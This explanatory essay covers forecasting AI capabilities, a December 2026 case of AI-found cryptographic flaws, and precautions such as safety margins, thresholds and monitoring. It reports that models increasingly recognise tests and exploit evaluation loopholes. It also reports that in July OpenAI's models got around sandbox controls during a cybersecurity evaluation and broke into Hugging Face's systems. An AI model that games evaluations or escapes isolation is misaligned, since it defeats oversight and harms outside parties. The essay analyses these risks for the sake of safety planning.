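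Experts combine trends and models with intuition, and they are the only source of forecasts for questions that have neither a trend nor a model. Averaging their forecasts helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and most of the experts who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem had much the same reasons.

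### When human performance stops being a yardstick

All of these methods rely on human performance in some way. Experts judge a task by how hard people find it. One mathematician on the panel remarked that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. AI systems nevertheless went from an olympiad gold to a Millennium problem in 14 months. Erdil's method uses the brain to show that a task is possible, so it gives no estimate for tasks that no brain has done. A trend line doesn't need a human standard, but forecasters usually want to know when it will cross the human level, and time horizons measure tasks by how many hours they take people.

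The human scores used to judge AI have always been rough. The best-known figure for human error in recognising images comes from two people, who got 5.1% and 12% wrong. Researchers announced that machines had overtaken humans when the machines' error rate fell below 5.1%. Human scores are also becoming rare. Karnofsky reviewed 21 benchmarks in a 2024 report from Stanford. AI was at or near the human level on eight and clearly behind on three, and the other ten had no human score for comparison.

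Tests also stop measuring progress once AI systems score near the maximum. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that Greg Burnham, also of Epoch AI, argued in May 2026 that new reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four convenient features: being text-only, being short, being easy to grade, and containing tasks that human experts do better than AI.

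Longer tasks take many more hours of skilled work to time. If researchers time three people on each of 50 tasks, and each task takes a working day, they need 1,200 hours of skilled work. If each task takes a month, they need about 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. Researchers can't measure how long people take to solve a problem that nobody has solved.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a test that consists of open problems, sorted by how significant mathematicians think a solution would be. Solving one would be real progress in mathematics, and the test can't run out of problems while mathematics still has open ones. But a problem's significance to mathematicians is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a machine, so a forecaster can't tell whether the next tier is one year away or ten. Pretraining loss and the hinted scaling laws described earlier avoid the human standard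 to varying degrees, but they measure something further from what people want to know.

### One date or many

"Artificial general intelligence" may not be worth forecasting, since AI systems can prove famous theorems and still fail at work that many people find manageable. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when most of its members would agree that it exists. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The experts' median forecast was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100.

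If a definition requires AI to master every ability, the forecast date is when it masters the last one. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of mastering each of ten kinds of work by 2035, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it masters all ten by then is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%. A forecaster could therefore give a date well after 2035 and still expect AI to have mastered eight of the ten by 2035. The date also depends on the exact definition and on who is on the panel, since the question is about what the panel's members will agree to.

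Forecasting is still useful despite this objection, because forecasters can predict each ability separately. The AI Digest's respondents did so for five benchmarks and were roughly right on most of them. Abilities also aren't completely independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together, so a general measure of capability helps predict each score. Some questions, such as whether a company could run with no human staff, depend on the ability that improves most slowly.

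Forecasting abilities one by one has its own weakness, because it misses any ability that nobody thought to list. A forecaster who had tracked every item in Ng's table since 2016 would not have been tracking programming or theorem proving.

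## Risks from unforeseen abilities and the precautions against them

An ability that nobody has listed has no test and no rule, and nobody has the job of defending against it. That makes it more dangerous than the same ability would be if people had seen it coming. The difference is mostly one of time. If a defence takes *D* months to build and people get *W* months of warning, they are vulnerable for

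*D* − *W*

months, or not at all if the warning comes early enough. Suppose banks need twelve months to protect themselves against a new kind of fraud. With fifteen months' warning they are ready before the first fraudster arrives. With four months' warning they are vulnerable for eight months, although the fraud is no cleverer.

Preparations against quantum computers show how much a forecast can help. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, but practical ones are still years away. Because experts saw the danger early, the US standards agency NIST already has "post-quantum" encryption standards, which should withstand such a machine. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish switching. Agencies must switch the most important systems by 2030 for encryption keys and by 2031 for digital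 signatures.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list unpredictability among five factors that make every other AI risk worse, because abilities often emerge faster than experts expect and safety measures fall behind. Mathematical abilities have often emerged faster than expected, but forecasters were about right on some benchmarks.

### Abilities that nobody has measured yet

Warning time can also be shorter than it looks, because a model may have an ability before anyone finds it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that got much better at adding large numbers once people told them to work step by step. One likely reason is that the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000. A model that answers immediately has to work out every carry before it writes anything,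 while a model that works from the right can deal with one column at a time. Someone who tested the models without the instruction would have underestimated their ability, even if they measured the scores correctly.

The software around a model also affects its performance, as the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Further training after pretraining can add even more. Under Ho and colleagues' fitted conversion, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a time horizon about 15 times as long. These are single comparisons, and the second isn't about prompting or tools, but both suggest that an early test can badly underestimate what people will later get out of a model. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

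Testers also make far fewer attempts than the public will. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, testers who make 300 attempts have a 74% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and for many attacks can easily tell which attempt worked.

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. Repeating tests won't help much if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises one.

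### The cryptography findings of December 2026

People trust an encryption method largely because others have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. Anthropic (2026), in its joint statement with OpenAI of 5 December, describes this as best practice. Until recently, humans made nearly all of those attempts.

A simple rule from probability theory shows why this matters. If a method has survived *n* years of attempts, and one began with no idea how likely a year's attempts were to succeed, the chance that it survives another *m* years' worth is

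(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If a security method has withstood 40 years of people's attempts to break it, the chance that it survives one more year is 98%. But if AI systems make 40 years' worth of attempts in that year, the chance falls to 51%. These estimates are crude, since they treat every year of attempts as equally promising. Still, a method's long record against people is weaker evidence of security once machines can make so many more attempts.

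Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, was a public sign of trouble. It described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

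On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed.

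The companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Some businesses also knew. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his firm had been briefed.

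The companies have not named any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

They were more specific about what is safe, saying that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and don't immediately threaten the public. Whitehouse likewise told people not to worry about their bank accounts, and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The findings are also unrelated to the theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic published on 30 November against lattice cryptography, a basis of the new standards. The timing caused some of the confusion, because for a day or more outsiders could not tell whether the NSA was warning about that attack. Geller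 (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticises the secrecy and argues that panic is an expensive way to upgrade computer systems. Even if nobody panics, secrecy can delay the most urgent upgrades. Suppose a company has ten systems, can upgrade one a month, and uses a weakened algorithm in two of them. If it knows which two, it can upgrade both in two months. If it has to upgrade in random order, it needs 7.3 months on average to reach both. In this invented example, secrecy delays the company's protection by about five months, so it is worthwhile only if it delays attackers for longer than that. Secrecy could well do so, because even the name of an algorithm would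 tell attackers where to look. Outsiders can't check, because the answer depends on the details the companies are withholding.

### How much warning there was

Anthropic's July paper warned the public of this kind of ability about four months before the NSA's announcement, but it didn't identify which deployed systems would turn out to be weak. Four months is also very little time to replace encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but are aiming for the first half of 2027 instead. The NCSC kept its deadline for the most important British systems at the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that it isn't optional.

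If, hypothetically, another laboratory repeated the discovery in mid-2028, the two companies would have been ready for a year, while an organisation that only just met the British deadline would be vulnerable for two and a half years. The companies' earlier dates are weak evidence of how serious the weaknesses are. They might reflect greater worry among those who know the most, but the companies can also upgrade faster than a hospital or a power grid, and they have a reputation to protect.

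Some information needed protecting much earlier. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they can. If a medical record has to stay secret until 2046 and someone copied the encrypted file in 2026, upgrading the encryption in 2027 won't protect that copy.

The world was fairly lucky that it had already built much of the defence to guard against quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in July by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since a switch to new algorithms was under way. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. If nobody had worried about quantum computers, people would now have to invent and test new standards before installing them.

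This wasn't strictly an unanticipated capability, because the companies were testing for it and Anthropic had publicly shown a milder form. The case is therefore partly a success for testing before release. It also isn't evidence of a capability jump, because without the dates of the discoveries, outsiders can't tell whether the ability grew gradually or whether an older model could have found the same weaknesses.

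### How large a safety margin to leave

A developer who tests a model at intervals has to allow for growth between the tests. METR's figures for how fast time horizons double, 3.5 months recently and about seven months over the longer run, give a way to calculate how much. If tests come every *t* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows between tests by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

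With tests every six months, that is a factor of 2<sup>6/3.5</sup> = 3.3 at the faster pace and 2<sup>6/7</sup> = 1.8 at the slower one. Six months is a realistic interval for at least some checks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to review its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them when later training changes what a model can do.

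Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete attacks that take a skilled person 40 hours. A developer who waits for a score of 40 hours may find out six months too late, so the warning threshold has to be lower. It also has to leave time to build safeguards, say three months, and perhaps allow for a sudden jump in ability. The table allows for a jump worth five months of progress, about how far o3 was ahead of the earlier trend.

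| What the margin allows for | Months | Margin if horizons double every 3.5 months | Alarm | Margin if they double every 7 months | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth between tests | 6 | 3.3 | 12 hours | 1.8 | 22 hours |
| Also building safeguards | 9 | 5.9 | 6.7 hours | 2.4 | 16 hours |
| Also a jump | 14 | 16 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 10 hours |

The right alarm threshold is therefore between 2.5 and 22 hours, depending on the pace and what one wants to allow for. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of almost five hours, would already have set off the lowest alarm.

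Setting a margin requires a forecast, because someone has to choose the doubling time, *d*. If a developer assumes seven months and it is actually 3.5, a margin of 1.8 lasts three months instead of six. More frequent testing reduces the effect of this mistake. With monthly tests at the faster pace, growth between tests is 1.2-fold, and the full margin falls from 16 to 5.9.

The time horizon used here is only a rough measure of danger. A horizon at a 50% success rate understates the danger when an attacker can try again. Many tasks in METR's tests also have nothing to do with attacks, so a model could become good at one kind of attack without much change in its horizon.

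### Precautions that need a forecast

Thresholds rely on forecasts the most, because someone has to decide in advance which abilities get a threshold and where to set it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" level of some dangerous ability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

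Thresholds can trigger precautions quickly, but only for abilities in the categories people thought to list. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, the company said that Astra had reached that level and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.

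A threshold can also require less certainty that a model is dangerous. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This kind of rule requires safeguards until a model is shown to be safe without them, so a late or inconclusive test does less harm. However, someone still has to foresee the specific danger, such as biological weapons.

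To test a model repeatedly during training, developers need to know which abilities to look for, but not when they will appear. The company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include tests during training and before and after release, along with efforts not to underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, partly because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

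AI models can do harm during the tests meant to measure how dangerous they are, before a check at release could prevent it. In July, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

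OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, use by staff and public release as separate stages, and requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

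Monitoring of this kind depends less on forecasts, because a monitor can detect that an agent has left its permitted environment even if nobody predicted how it would do so. Monitoring is much weaker against abilities that produce only text. If a model writes a page of mathematics that undermines an encryption method, the monitor will catch it only if a person or program understands the page.

Early access for governments brings in testers with different knowledge. Officials may know, for example, which old systems still depend on a weak algorithm. OpenAI wants public institutions to evaluate models before release. The benefit depends on how long it takes to defend against what the testers find. Getting a model 30 days before release may give officials enough time to fix a flaw in a program, but it covers only about 2% of a four-year change of encryption. The government received the cryptographic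 findings before the models were released, but the full switch will still take years.

### Resilience

General resilience needs the least foresight. One form is cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that their owners can easily replace one encryption method with another. An update can change the method if it is a software setting, but if it is part of a chip, someone has to replace the chip. Agility shortens *D*, whichever method fails. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends it because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, considers it a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

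Anthropic says its attack on lattice cryptography has no practical consequences today but lowers long-term confidence in the kind of lattices it studied. An organisation that replaces its old encryption with a lattice method it can't easily change is making a new forecast that this method will last.

Building resilience still requires some forecasting, since someone has to decide which systems to strengthen and by when. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But strong access controls and quick updates help against many attacks, including ones no one has thought of. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover, though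 these were worth fixing even without AI.

### Whether the precautions cost too much

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, so one can reasonably object that wide safety margins and repeated reviews are too burdensome. Delays keep useful models from customers and from the people who defend computer networks. If every new model triggers a warning, people soon stop heeding the warnings. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. Most precautions are voluntary, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that other countries have AI laboratories too, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

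Whether the objection holds depends on how many abilities a precaution covers and how many jumps are harmful, as some invented figures show. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and would halve the damage from a surprise that does $200 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the chance of such a surprise is above 2% a year. At the rough historical rate of one large jump per trend every 740 years, the chance for any single ability is about 0.14%, far too low to justify the precaution. If the precaution covers a hundred abilities, the chance rises to about 14%, which is more than enough. If only one jump in ten were harmful, the chance would fall to 1.4%, and the precaution would again cost slightly too much.

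So the objection is strong against expensive measures aimed at one unlikely ability, but much weaker against monitoring or being ready to respond quickly, which help with many possible abilities. Even sceptics of sudden change accept something like this. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani, who expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on people and organisations, call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

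Another problem with the objection is that much of the margin has nothing to do with jumps. At the faster pace, a developer who is certain that no jump will ever happen can reduce the margin from 16 to 5.9, but no further, because the remaining 5.9 is needed to cover steady growth during the six months between tests and the three months it takes to build safeguards.

A developer can also match the size of its response to the strength of the evidence. In the 40-hour example, a score of 2.5 hours could prompt the developer to test monthly instead of every six months, without stopping anything. Monthly testing reduces the margin the developer needs to 5.9, so work on the safeguards could wait until the score reached 6.7 hours. If progress slowed before then, the false alarm would have led only to a few extra tests.
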